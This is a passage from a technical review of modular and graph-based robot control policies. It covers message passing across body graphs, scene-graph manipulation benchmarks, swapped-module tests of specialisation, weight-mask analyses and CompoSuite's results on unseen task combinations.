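A limb's parent is its neighbor toward the torso, and its children are its neighbors on the other side. π₁ and π₂ are four-layer networks, and each message contains 32 numbers. The torso receives information from both legs before it sends anything back, and it can send each leg a different message. Identical modules can therefore swing one leg forward while the other pushes back. In *NerveNet*, information instead moves one edge per round, so it may not cross a long body in a fixed number of rounds.

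Huang and colleagues removed limbs from standard simulated bodies to make 12 walkers, 8 humanoids and 15 cheetahs. They trained on about 80% of the variants in each collection and tested on the rest. The policy achieved high rewards on unseen bodies when messages traveled both ways. With messages in only one direction, it partly learned to walk with four to seven limbs, but learned nothing useful for walkers with two or three, which need a different gait. A two-limb walker, for example, can only hop. A monolithic network with zeros for missing limbs did poorly in every collection, even on the bodies it had trained on.

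### Does the body's graph help?

Both studies attributed these results to the body's structure. Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *My Body is a Cage* by training Shared Modular Policies with three wirings of the graph: the true body graph, a star that attaches all limbs to one center, and a line that ignores the body's shape. The star did as well as the true graph, and the line did worse. *NerveNet* performed about equally well with all wirings, with the star slightly ahead.

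They attribute this to the distance messages have to travel. If each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot, a message from one foot to the other crosses six edges in the body graph but only two in a star centered on the torso. At each step, the network has to fit the message into a vector of limited size, which can lose information. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a well-known problem in graph learning, where the best structure for passing messages may not match the graph that comes with the data.

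In the star graph, each node's input still includes the limb's type and its position relative to the torso, so the network can distinguish a left thigh from a right foot without relying on the edges. Kurin and colleagues then replaced the body graph with a transformer, whose self-attention layers let every limb exchange information directly with every other. This policy, Amorpheus, learned faster than Shared Modular Policies and reached higher returns.

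The rewiring experiments measured performance on bodies used in training, so they don't show whether the true graph helps with new ones. Kurin and colleagues compared Amorpheus with Shared Modular Policies on seven unseen bodies. Amorpheus had the higher average on five, including 666 against 176 on a three-limb walker, and Shared Modular Policies had the higher average on two of the three cheetahs. Each method had only three training runs, so the averages are very uncertain. On one walker, Amorpheus scored 1,171 with a standard error of 833. The evidence against using the body graph for unseen bodies is therefore weak.

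### New combinations of known types

Most of these tests change how many known parts there are or which of them are missing. Adding a fourth cube, for example, adds messages of a familiar kind. New combinations of parts can require new kinds of message. If a policy has trained on scenes with only cubes and scenes with only switches, M has never computed a message from a switch to a cube, but it must do so when a scene contains both. The same problem occurs in a chain of modules when the edge between two of them is untrained.

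Zhou and colleagues tested this separately and called it "stitching." In one test, a policy trained on pushing two cubes and on flipping two switches had to do both in one episode. Each training scene had two objects and the test scene had four, so this test changed the number of objects as well as the combination. Their other test isolates the combination better. The policy trained on pushing two cubes and on stacking one cube on another, and then had to push one cube into place and stack the other on top.

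Self-attention solved this push-and-stack task in 60% of attempts without further training. The ordinary network solved it in 5%, although it averaged above 35% on both training tasks. On the cubes and switches, both structured policies did worse than the hand-written controller, and part of this gap was already present in training. Deep Sets reached 100% on two switches when trained on them alone, but 48% when it was also trained on pushing.

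Zhou and colleagues' results on network size also suggest that handling more objects and combining skills are distinct abilities. When they added a second layer to ρ, the function Deep Sets applies to the sum, the network got worse at handling five or six cubes and better at push-and-stack. A simpler function seems to extrapolate better to more objects, while a new combination of skills benefits from a function that can represent more complex behavior.

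The new combination can also be of properties within a single node. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) uses seven combinations of shape and color in training and two others in testing. The module that encodes an object has to treat shape and color separately, but no new pair of objects has to exchange messages.

### Scene graphs that leave things out

Zhou et al. and Mambelli et al. gave their policies exact object positions from the simulator, and both named camera input as a next step. In *Compose by Focus*, Qi, Chen and Yang (2025) build the graph from camera images. Their policy learns short skills, such as putting one vegetable in a basket, from demonstrations on a clean table. In the test, the robot must carry out several of these skills in a cluttered scene.

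A large vision-language model divides the task into steps and identifies the objects each step needs. Another pretrained model outlines these objects in the image, and depth data turns the outlines into sets of 3D points. The gripper and the relevant objects become the nodes, and the vision-language model labels the edges with relations such as "inside." Two layers of message passing with attention update the nodes, and the policy averages them into one vector. The skill description, the robot's pose and this vector then guide a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short series of actions by removing the noise step by step.

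Qi and colleagues compared this with a plain diffusion policy on images, with DP3, which uses 3D points of the scene, and with π0, a large pretrained robot policy. All methods trained on the same demonstrations, 100 per skill, and could use the same kind of high-level plan. The scores give the average share of skills completed in each simulated task, over 50 starting positions:

| Composed task | Scene graph | Diffusion policy | DP3 | π0 |
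|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one cube out of a bin, put another in | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Sort objects by color | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Block stacking game | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Use two tools | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Use tools around obstacles | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The plain diffusion policy scored at least 0.98 on single skills, so it had learned the individual skills but failed when the scene contained all of them. When a real robot had to put all the vegetables in the basket, the scene-graph policy scored 0.97 and π0 scored 0.05. Clutter alone doesn't explain π0's failure, since π0 scored 1.0 at picking up a single vegetable among distractors.

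These results provide little evidence about whether a graph network can handle more nodes. When the robot learns to pick up a carrot, the graph's three nodes are the hand, the carrot and the basket. The graph has the same three nodes when the robot picks up the carrot from a crowded table, because the other vegetables have been filtered out. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the new scene look like a training scene.

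The graph seems to add something beyond this filter. Qi and colleagues kept the plan and the selection of objects but merged the objects' points into one set, and the policy did worse. In another test, they kept the nodes separate but joined their vectors end to end instead of passing messages between them. That version failed when they shuffled the order of the objects, but the graph version did not.

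### GraphPoint and CoMani

*GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) introduced CoMani, a simulated benchmark that tests new combinations more strictly. One part of it combines three objects (a bowl, cream cheese and a wine bottle), three targets (a plate, a stove and a cabinet) and two relations ("on" and "to the right of") into 18 tasks, 12 for training and 6 for testing. For example, a robot might be trained to put the bowl to the right of the plate in one task and on the stove in another, then be tested on putting it on the plate. Wherever possible, tasks start from identical scenes, so a policy cannot infer the task from the image.

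The GraphPoint policy uses a language model to identify the gripper, the object to move and the target from the instruction. It represents the object and the target by 32 points each and the gripper by six, with positions relative to the gripper's tip. One shared network encodes all three, and an added vector identifies the role of each. Messages then pass between the gripper and the object and between the object and the target, but never directly between the gripper and the target. The action ("put") and the relation ("on") adjust the calculations in each layer. GraphPoint then predicts a path for the gripper's six points and uses the robot's geometry to convert it into poses.

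Luo and Wang ran 30 trials per task. These are the success rates for GraphPoint and three of the seven policies they compared it with:

| Policy | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GraphPoint | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.1% | 48.3% |
| DP3 | 73.6% | 57.2% |
| Scene graphs of Qi and colleagues | 46.1% | 2.8% |

The policy in the last row scored low on held-out combinations despite having a scene graph. It also succeeded in fewer than half of the trials on trained combinations, and Luo and Wang attribute its low held-out score to this incomplete learning. Comparing GraphPoint with π0.5 is more informative, because π0.5 had learned the trained combinations nearly as well.

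Another part of CoMani changes the action. GraphPoint again has the best held-out average, 68.9% against 60.0% for DP3 and 57.8% for π0.5, but its lead comes from a single task. In that task the robot must rotate the cream cheese, when the only object it rotated in training was a stove knob. GraphPoint succeeded in 76.7% of trials, and the other methods failed every trial. On the two remaining held-out tasks, which swap putting and sweeping, GraphPoint averaged 65%, DP3 90% and π0.5 about 87%.

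Luo and Wang also trained policies only on single steps, then tested them on three-step instructions. GraphPoint completed all three steps in 50.8% of trials when the simulator signaled the end of each step, and in 38.3% when it had to detect this itself. None of the four other policies completed even two steps. When two of the three steps were held-out combinations, GraphPoint completed all three in only one of 20 trials (5%) with the simulator's signal and three of 20 (15%) without it.

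Luo and Wang then changed one part of GraphPoint at a time and repeated the test with 18 tasks:

| Version | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Instruction not split into action and relation | 96.1% | 77.2% |
| Direct messages between gripper and target | 95.3% | 63.9% |
| No hiding of object shapes in training | 90.6% | 44.4% |
| All points in a single set | 82.8% | 27.8% |
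| Absolute positions | 92.5% | 25.0% |

Hiding a shape means collapsing all of an object's points into one, which happens in a random 5% of training cases. This discourages the network from linking a shape to the relation it usually appeared with.

The third row bears on the dispute about body graphs. Adding direct messages between gripper and target barely changed success on trained combinations but lowered it by 16 percentage points on held-out ones. Rewiring the body graph similarly made little difference to Kurin and colleagues' results on trained bodies. Restricting the connections can therefore matter for recombination even when it makes no visible difference in training, at least in this manipulation task.

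Using positions relative to the gripper had a larger effect than the connections. With absolute positions, GraphPoint still succeeded on 92.5% of trained combinations, but its success on held-out combinations fell from 80% to 25%. Devin and colleagues and Mendez and colleagues also gave their modules positions that relate objects to the gripper, but neither group measured how much this contributed to recombination.

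## How can one tell whether a module has specialised?

A module is named for when the policy uses it, which may not match what it has learned. For example, CompoSuite's plate module runs in every plate task. If a single kind of grasp worked for both plates and boxes, the plate and box modules could learn the same thing, and the policy would still succeed. A module has specialised to the degree that it does the job of its own element and no other. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* that modular designs guarantee composition but not specialisation.

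Giving each module its own weights doesn't guarantee specialisation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varies how strongly the parts of a small network are separated and measures their specialisation in three ways. The measures broadly agreed, but the parts specialised only when their separation was extreme. A system's description of its modules can also be wrong. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), the stored description listed a module for each phase of a robot's task, but the code contained four whole-task policies that took control in turn on a fixed schedule.

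### Swapping one module

The swapped-module test looks for specialization by experiment. For a CompoSuite policy made of the wall, plate, shelf and Panda modules, it goes like this:

1. Run the policy on its own task from a fixed set of starting positions, and record how often it succeeds.
2. Replace the plate module with a sibling (another module of the same type), such as the box module. Keep the other modules, the task and the starting positions the same, and retrain nothing.
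3. Run the new policy from the same positions, and compare its success rate and its movements with those of the original.

If the plate module has specialized, success should fall.

A replacement module's inputs and outputs must be compatible with the rest of the policy. In Devin and colleagues' design, the robot module for a three-joint arm outputs three torques, so it cannot drive a four-joint arm, and they swapped only task modules. All of CompoSuite's arms have seven joints, so robot modules can be swapped there too. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* swaps whole skills that run in turns.

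### Three held-out combinations

Devin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with one held-out combination of robot and task.

In the first experiment, red, green, yellow and black blocks lie at random positions, and the robot has to reach for the block of a given color. The robots are a four-joint arm and two three-joint arms with links of different lengths. The policy has to find the block in a camera image. Three robots and four colors make 12 combinations, and training covered all of them except the four-joint arm reaching for the black block.

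Another experiment, also with camera images, uses the same kinds of arm on three tasks: reaching a target, pushing a block to a goal and inserting a peg into a hole. Colors mean different things in different tasks, so the policy cannot rely on one color to mark the goal. Training left out the combination of the four-joint arm and the block-pushing task.

For both held-out combinations, Devin and colleagues compared the right task module with a wrong one and with a random network. The wrong module was the one for another color in the reaching task and the one for reaching in the pushing task. They measured the final distance from the arm's tip to the black block in the reaching task, and from the pushed block to its goal in the pushing task, averaged over the last five time steps. A perfect policy would score 0.

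| Held-out task | Test position | Right module | Wrong module | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach black block | 1 | 0.12 | 2.34 | 1.16 |
| | 2 | 0.28 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| | 3 | 0.21 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| | 4 | 0.08 | 2.41 | 1.29 |
| Push block | 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 1.79 |
| | 3 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| | 4 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 0.94 |

The right module did best at every position. In the reaching task, the wrong module did even worse than a random network. This may be because the arm went straight to a block of another color, but Devin and colleagues reported only the distance to the black block. In the pushing task, the wrong module did about as badly as the random network. A block that the arm never touches stays at its starting distance, whether the arm reaches for the wrong thing or moves at random, so the measured distance can't distinguish the two.

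The four-joint arm's module had trained with the wrong task modules but never with the right ones. Each policy with a wrong module had therefore been trained for a different task, so an untrained connection cannot explain its failure. The right modules succeeded even though their connection to the arm's module was untrained. This is good evidence that the task modules had learned different jobs and that the arm's module could use all of them, although each task was tested at only four positions.

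In the remaining experiment, arms with three, four and five joints pull a drawer horizontally, push a drawer vertically or push a block. The policy receives target coordinates instead of images. Training left out the combination of the three-joint arm and the horizontal drawer, and this time the right modules failed on it zero-shot. Success rates can't distinguish the right modules from the wrong ones when both fail, so Devin and colleagues used the assembled policies as starting points for further training.

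The right combination learned fastest, even though it trained without shaping, an extra term in the cost that guides the gripper towards the drawer. A new network learned more slowly with shaping and made no progress without it. The vertical-drawer module was also a poor starting point, although it had trained with the same arm. The horizontal-drawer module had therefore learned something useful about its own task, even if it could not yet do that task with this arm.

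### Wrong descriptors in CompoSuite

CompoSuite reports a larger test on agents trained on 224 of the 256 tasks. In the modular agent, the task descriptor selects the modules, so changing one element of the descriptor swaps one module. The monolithic agent has no modules to swap, but it receives the descriptor as an input, so the same test can be run on it.

Each task has 12 descriptors that are wrong in exactly one element, because each of the four factors has three other elements. The developers ran the agents with these descriptors, ranked the three wrong elements of each factor by how well the agent did with them, and averaged the results for each rank over all tasks.

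A wrong robot, object or objective consistently lowered performance by a lot, especially for the modular agent, and the effect of a wrong robot was drastic. A wrong obstacle mattered much less, especially for the monolithic agent. The developers infer that the monolithic agent had learned a policy that partly ignores the obstacle.

A small drop could also mean that the obstacle modules do overlapping things. A path around a wall still works when there is no wall, so the wall module can do well in a task without obstacles even if it has fully specialised. Swapping the modules for the wall and the doorway in front of the object should matter, because those obstacles block opposite regions, but the averages include both kinds of swap.

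The result for robots is ambiguous in another way. If the IIWA module controls a Jaco arm, it receives joint readings from a body it never trained on and outputs target angles meant for the IIWA. The arm may soon reach positions that no module encountered in training, so every module receives unfamiliar inputs. The drop in performance shows that the robot modules aren't interchangeable, but not how much each problem contributed.

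### Did the agent borrow a similar policy?

An agent can succeed on an unseen task without recombining modules if it treats it as a familiar one. For example, it might handle an unseen shelf task exactly as it handled the same task with a different obstacle.

CompoSuite tested whether agents succeeded on unseen tasks by borrowing the policy for a similar training task. For each unseen task on which an agent had some success, the paper compared the training tasks that differed from it in one element and picked the one whose policy worked best on the unseen task. It then measured how well that policy's success predicted the agent's. R², the share of the variation in the agent's success that this prediction accounts for (from 0 to 1), was 0.19 for the monolithic agent and 0.03 for the modular one. The paper concluded that borrowing was an unlikely explanation, even for the monolithic agent.

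A low R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures whether two success rates vary together, not whether they are similar. If the borrowed policy succeeded in about 80% of trials on every unseen task while the agent's own success rate varied between 70% and 90%, R² would be close to 0, even though borrowing worked about as well on average.

The wrong-descriptor test helps here because using a policy from a neighboring task is the same as running the agent with one wrong element in its descriptor. The test also covered unseen tasks. Performance dropped sharply with a wrong robot, object or objective, which is evidence against borrowing from tasks that differ in one of these. It dropped less with a wrong obstacle, so the agent may borrow to some extent from tasks that differ only in the obstacle.

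### Why success can fall without specialization

Two modules can do the same job without being interchangeable. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CarRacing, a simulated driving game seen from above. It divides each policy into an encoder, which turns images into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into driving commands.

Complete policies trained on green grass scored 829 on average. When Ricciardi and colleagues connected encoders to controllers from other training runs, with the same grass and driving task but a different random seed, the average score fell to 175. The new encoder had learned the same job as the one it replaced, so a difference in jobs cannot explain the drop.

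In a later paper, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues added a translation step between the encoder and the controller. The step multiplies the encoder's vector by a matrix and adds constants. The matrix and constants are estimated from pairs of matching images. With this step and no further training of either part, the average score was 822. The encoder's output had already contained the information the controller needed, but in a form the controller could not use.

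A poor score after translation is harder to interpret, because the translation itself can cause it. The same method worked much less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small translation errors are enough to cause crashes there.

Sibling modules from the same training run are less likely to have incompatible codes, since they have usually trained with some of the same partners. But the receiving module may still get inputs that never occurred in its training. In the earlier receptor example, this makes the arm move arbitrarily, even if the block module has learned its own job well.

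### An invented example with controls

Controls can separate some of these explanations. Suppose three policies, A, B and C, each put a plate on a shelf in 90 of 100 trials. A plate has to be gripped by its edge from the side, and a box from above. An engineer tries other modules in the plate module's slot and counts the successes:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plate module | 90 | 90 | 90 |
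| Box module | 20 | 20 | 88 |
| Untrained module with random weights | 5 | 18 | 87 |
| Plate module from another training run | 84 | 22 | 89 |
| Trials with the box module in which the gripper comes from above | 85 | 12 | 3 |

The basic swap test lowers performance by 70 points in both Policy A and Policy B. In Policy A, a plate module from another training run lowers performance by only 6 points, so the change of run explains little of the 70-point drop. A module from another run can work only if something fixed the interface in advance, for example by having the modules exchange a physical quantity such as a tool pose. After the basic swap, Policy A's gripper also comes from above in 85 trials, which means the robot is treating the plate as a box. This change in behavior to match the swapped module is stronger evidence of specialization than the drop itself.

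In Policy B, the copy does almost as badly as the box module. They differ by 2 points, and with 100 trials each, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. The box module also does hardly better than random weights, and the gripper rarely comes from above. These results suggest that the box module's output does not reach the arm in a usable form. The plate and box modules may still have specialized, but the engineer would need to translate between their codes to find out.

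The copy may do worse than the box module simply because it has never trained with the modules around it, whereas the box module may have. The engineer should therefore also look at the robot's movements.

In Policy C, random weights leave success almost unchanged, so the other modules can apparently handle the plate without this one. If random weights had reduced success to 5 while the box module kept it at 88, the slot would matter, but the plate and box modules would have learned much the same job.

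The engineer also has to run the box module on a box. If it fails there too, it may just be badly trained. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes the corresponding standard in neuroscience, double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the opposite. The two modules would meet this standard if each succeeded on its own object and failed on the other's.

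### Weight masks

A monolithic network has no labeled parts to swap, so researchers must first find out which weights do what. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a method for this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They train a network on a whole problem, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask for one part of the problem. The mask keeps or removes each weight.

Each weight i has a number lᵢ, and training keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. The mask learns by minimizing:

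loss on the chosen part + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes the probabilities down, so a weight tends to survive only if the chosen part of the problem needs it. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask can't change the values of the weights it keeps, so what remains is usually part of the network's original solution. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and parts seem to overlap more than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights that the task needs.

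Csordás and colleagues look for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it applies the same ones wherever the same function occurs. A policy whose modules will be recombined needs both. For example, it may need different weights for handling plates and boxes, but it should handle a plate with the same weights whichever arm is attached.

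To test for reuse, they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. (All sums are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count.) A network could route both pairs through one adder in its hidden layers. The masks for an ordinary feedforward network gave these accuracies:

| Weights left in the network | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
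| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those needed for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

Removing the weights for one sum barely affected the other. This double dissociation is evidence against reuse here, because the network had learned addition twice. LSTMs, networks that process their input over several steps, separated the two sums even more cleanly.

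In the test for specialization, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle. When Csordás and colleagues removed the addition weights from the feedforward network, its accuracy fell to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, so the separation was only partial. With only the addition weights left, the network tended to add the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. Like the gripper in Policy A, it followed the part that remained. The LSTM tended to produce answers that fit neither operation.

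In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same function. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because networks have difficulty learning to send data to a shared part. The same weights have to both move and transform the data, and the network has to convert data from different sources into the same form before one part can process both. Modular policies avoid some of this difficulty because the designer connects the modules, and every task with a plate uses the same plate module.

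### Could the masks be misleading?

A method that finds little sharing might be unable to detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues tested for this problem by copying the input and output weights of one pair of numbers to the other pair, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in the hidden layers. They also trained pairs of masks for the same target on an image classifier, and the two masks in a pair shared about 93% of their combined weights.

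Redundancy is a more serious problem. When Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers of the addition network intact and removed only the hidden weights needed for one sum, the network still got about 90% of both sums right. The hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition. Removing a part may therefore have little effect even if the network normally uses it, and the same could happen in a swapped-module test.

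They also applied masks to SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into a series of actions. They first trained the network on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only alone, although other actions appeared in combinations. The masks removed weights that the network needed for combinations with "jump", including almost half of the output weights for that action in the LSTM. The full network could carry out those commands, but it had learned weights specific to certain combinations. The equivalent in a policy would be separate weights for a plate held by a Panda and a plate held by a Jaco.

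### Later studies of ordinary networks

Later work partly supports these findings. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023) repeats the test with addition and multiplication in a two-layer transformer, and finds that the masks overlap more in the first layer than in the second. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) searches for weights that carry out one specific step of a task, whereas Csordás and colleagues tested whether the weights for some commands also serve others.

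In one task from a study of specialisation, a network has to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which show one shape inside another and touching it. The researchers looked for separate subnetworks that detect "inside" and "touching". When they found one, they removed it and checked whether the network lost that ability but kept the other. Many image and language networks passed this test, at least in part. In a task that combined number and contact, the network seemed to use a small subnetwork to detect contact but many weights across the network to detect number.

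Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of their result patterns did not differ significantly from this control, so a subnetwork found by masking may be partly a product of the search itself. They left open how such subnetworks relate to success on new combinations.

There is some evidence that language models reuse parts across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) GPT-2 Medium uses to solve two language tasks. About 78% of these heads were the same in both. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) identified the parts of a transformer responsible for ten operations on strings of text, and combined them to represent more complex functions. The lack of sharing in the addition networks therefore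 doesn't generalise to every network and task.

Silencing neurons one at a time can also miss specialisation, because two tasks may depend on different combinations of the same neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A serves one task and B another. If A = 3 and B = 1, the neurons have activities 4 and 2, and silencing either one disturbs both tasks. Setting both to their average, 3, preserves A and erases only B.

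Saha and colleagues found this pattern in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly they could separate the task of responding in the direction opposite a stimulus from the task of picking the stronger of two stimuli. In networks of one type, removing individual neurons gave a score of 0.00, but removing learned combinations of their activities gave 0.47. Masks on individual weights could also miss such structure. A swapped-module test avoids this problem when it replaces a whole module, because the designer has already set the module's boundary.

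The way a network is trained can also make its parts easier to separate. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a penalty on large weights that drives many of them to zero. They silenced each weight in turn, rather than learning a mask, and measured how much each output changed. They then kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation.

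Without the penalty, these subnetworks were large and performed only part of their own calculation. With a strong enough penalty, they were much smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network. Most of the specialization was in the deeper layers, while the early layers remained shared. Shi and colleagues also reconnected the extracted parts differently to reproduce a composite calculation without retraining. The network had already learned that calculation, so this shows that its parts can be rearranged, but not that they would work in a held-out combination.

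## How well do recombined modules solve tasks they were not trained on?

A module can do its own job without the assembled policy succeeding, as happened with the horizontal drawer in Devin and colleagues' experiments. The share of held-out combinations that a policy completes is a more direct measure of recombination. Devin and colleagues tested three such combinations, while *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) tested up to 200 at a time. Its modular agent succeeded in 88% of attempts at unseen tasks after training on 224 of the 256 tasks, but in only 8% after training on 56.

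### What a CompoSuite task demands

Mendez and colleagues chose the elements so that a policy for one task would rarely work on another. The gripper can pick up the box from above but must grasp the upright dumbbell by its bar from the side. The hollow box is too wide to grasp across, so the gripper must hold one of its edges. The four arms have the same two-finger gripper but differ in size, joint layout, and the range and strength of each joint.

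Each episode lasts up to 500 time steps and starts with the object at a random place in the left of two bins. If the reward came only at the end of a completed task, an untrained arm would almost never receive any, so the reward rises in stages. For picking up a box and placing it in the right bin, the stages are:

| What the robot has achieved | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The gripper nears the box | 0 to 0.2 |
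| The gripper holds the box | 0.3 |
| The box rises to carrying height | up to 0.5 |
| The box moves to the right bin | up to 0.7 |
| The box sinks into the bin | up to 0.9 |
| The box is in the bin and the gripper is still close | 1 |

The robot receives the highest value that applies. The other objectives change the later stages. Shelf tasks add a stage for turning the gripper towards the shelf, and trash can tasks reward letting go of the object. Push tasks have no lifting stage, and the episode ends if the robot lifts the object off the table, which prevents it from carrying the object to the goal.

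An attempt succeeds if the reward reaches 1 at any step. The return, which is the sum of the rewards over all 500 steps, can be a misleading substitute for the success rate. A robot that grasps the box early and then holds it still can collect about 150 of a possible 500 without succeeding. The success rate is lenient too, since it includes attempts in which a pushed object slides through the goal and out again.

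### The agents

Mendez and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- Single-task agents, each with its own small network for one task. They can't attempt unseen tasks, so they serve only as a baseline for training.
- A monolithic agent, with one larger network for all tasks and the task descriptor as an input.
- A modular agent, with one module per element in the usual chain.

All three were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training lasted 10 million steps on each training task.

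The monolithic and modular agents have about the same total number of weights, so the comparison is fair with respect to size. Any one modular policy uses only a quarter of the modular agent's weights, because it contains one of the four modules of each type. The modular agent still has an advantage because it receives the state already divided among its modules, while the monolithic agent has to learn which numbers in the state belong together.

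### Success on unseen tasks

The agents had these success rates on tasks absent from training:

| Training tasks | Unseen tasks | Monolithic | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 random tasks | 32 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 56 random tasks | 200 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 32 of the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm | 32 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 56 tasks, only one of them pick and place | 63 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The modular agent was far ahead with 224 training tasks and behind in the other three tests.

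Training scores did not reliably predict performance on unseen tasks. The single-task agents succeeded in about 40% of attempts on their own tasks. With 56 training tasks, the monolithic and modular agents had similar success rates in training, both slightly higher than that of the single-task agents. On unseen tasks, the monolithic agent succeeded more than twice as often as the modular one. In a smaller test with no obstacles in any task, the modular agent did better than the monolithic one in training but worse on unseen tasks.

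With 224 training tasks, the modular agent succeeded roughly 80% of the time in training, about twice the rate of the single-task agents. The monolithic agent did no better than it had with 56 tasks. On unseen tasks, the modular agent succeeded 88% of the time and the monolithic agent 41%. Both rates are close to the agents' success in training, so the monolithic agent did worse on new combinations mainly because it had learned much less in training. Mendez and colleagues suggest that it used separate parts of its network for different tasks and ran out of capacity as tasks were added.

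### Why fewer tasks hurt the modular agent more

Each module learns only from the tasks that use it. On average, that is 56 tasks when there are 224 training tasks, and 14 when there are 56. In the monolithic network, all 56 tasks update the same weights. If the Panda and the Jaco both have to reach towards a plate, the monolithic agent can in principle learn part of that movement once, whereas the two robot modules must each learn their part separately.

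Missing pairs of neighboring modules are probably not the main cause. The chain allows 48 such pairs, and a random draw of 56 training tasks omits fewer than one on average, so most held-out tasks contain only pairs that were trained together. But each pair appears in an average of only 3.5 of those 56 tasks, compared with 14 when training uses 224 tasks, so its modules have had few chances to learn to work together with different modules in the rest of the chain.

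The larger training set also gave the agents more practice. At 10 million steps per task, they trained for 560 million steps on 56 tasks and 2.24 billion steps on 224 tasks. The modular agent might have done better on unseen tasks if it had practised the same 56 tasks for four times as long. Mendez and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not separate the effect of more varied tasks from that of more practice.

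The number of tasks per module also can't fully explain the results. Mendez and colleagues ran four smaller tests in which one element was the same in every task. Each test had 32 training tasks, so the module for the constant element was used in all 32 and every other module in about eight.

| Element in every task | Monolithic | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Pick and place | 0.22 | 0.40 |
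| No obstacle | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Hollow box | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The monolithic agent did well only when the arm stayed the same. Mendez and colleagues take this as evidence that transfer between arms is especially hard, which fits the drastic effect of a wrong robot in the wrong-descriptor test. It is harder to explain why the modular agent succeeded more than three times as often with a constant objective as with a constant arm, since its modules had about the same amount of training in all four tests. The objective modules may be the hardest to train on eight tasks because they have to produce different sequences of movements, but the paper does not test this.

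### Learning from recorded data

A reinforcement learning agent has to discover how to grip a plate before it can reuse that skill. Hussing and colleagues removed this difficulty by recording a million time steps for each of the 256 tasks and training new agents on the recordings alone, which is known as offline learning. They made four datasets of different quality:

- expert: from a policy trained to succeed in 90% of attempts on every task
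- medium: from a policy trained to succeed in 30%
- medium-replay: a sample of everything an agent did while it was learning to reach 30%
- warmstart: from the early training of separate agents, with about 1% success

One pair of agents imitated the recorded actions. The other pair used implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that uses the recorded rewards to favor better actions over worse ones. In each pair, one agent was monolithic and the other had the same chain of modules as in CompoSuite. After training on 224 tasks, they had these success rates on the 32 tasks left out:

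| Training data | Monolithic imitation | Modular imitation | Monolithic Q-learning | Modular Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Medium-replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With expert data, the modular agents outperformed monolithic ones by 15 and 18 percentage points. When the agents learned by trial and error on the same number of tasks, the gap was 47 points, almost entirely because the monolithic agent did much worse. A large part of the modular agent's lead in CompoSuite may therefore come from learning its training tasks more easily, and only a smaller part from better recombining what it learned.

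Modules did not help on the medium-replay data, which was the weakest. Neither imitation agent succeeded at all, and the two Q-learning agents performed equally well. The imitation agents still averaged returns above 90 on the unseen tasks, so they often completed some of the early stages.

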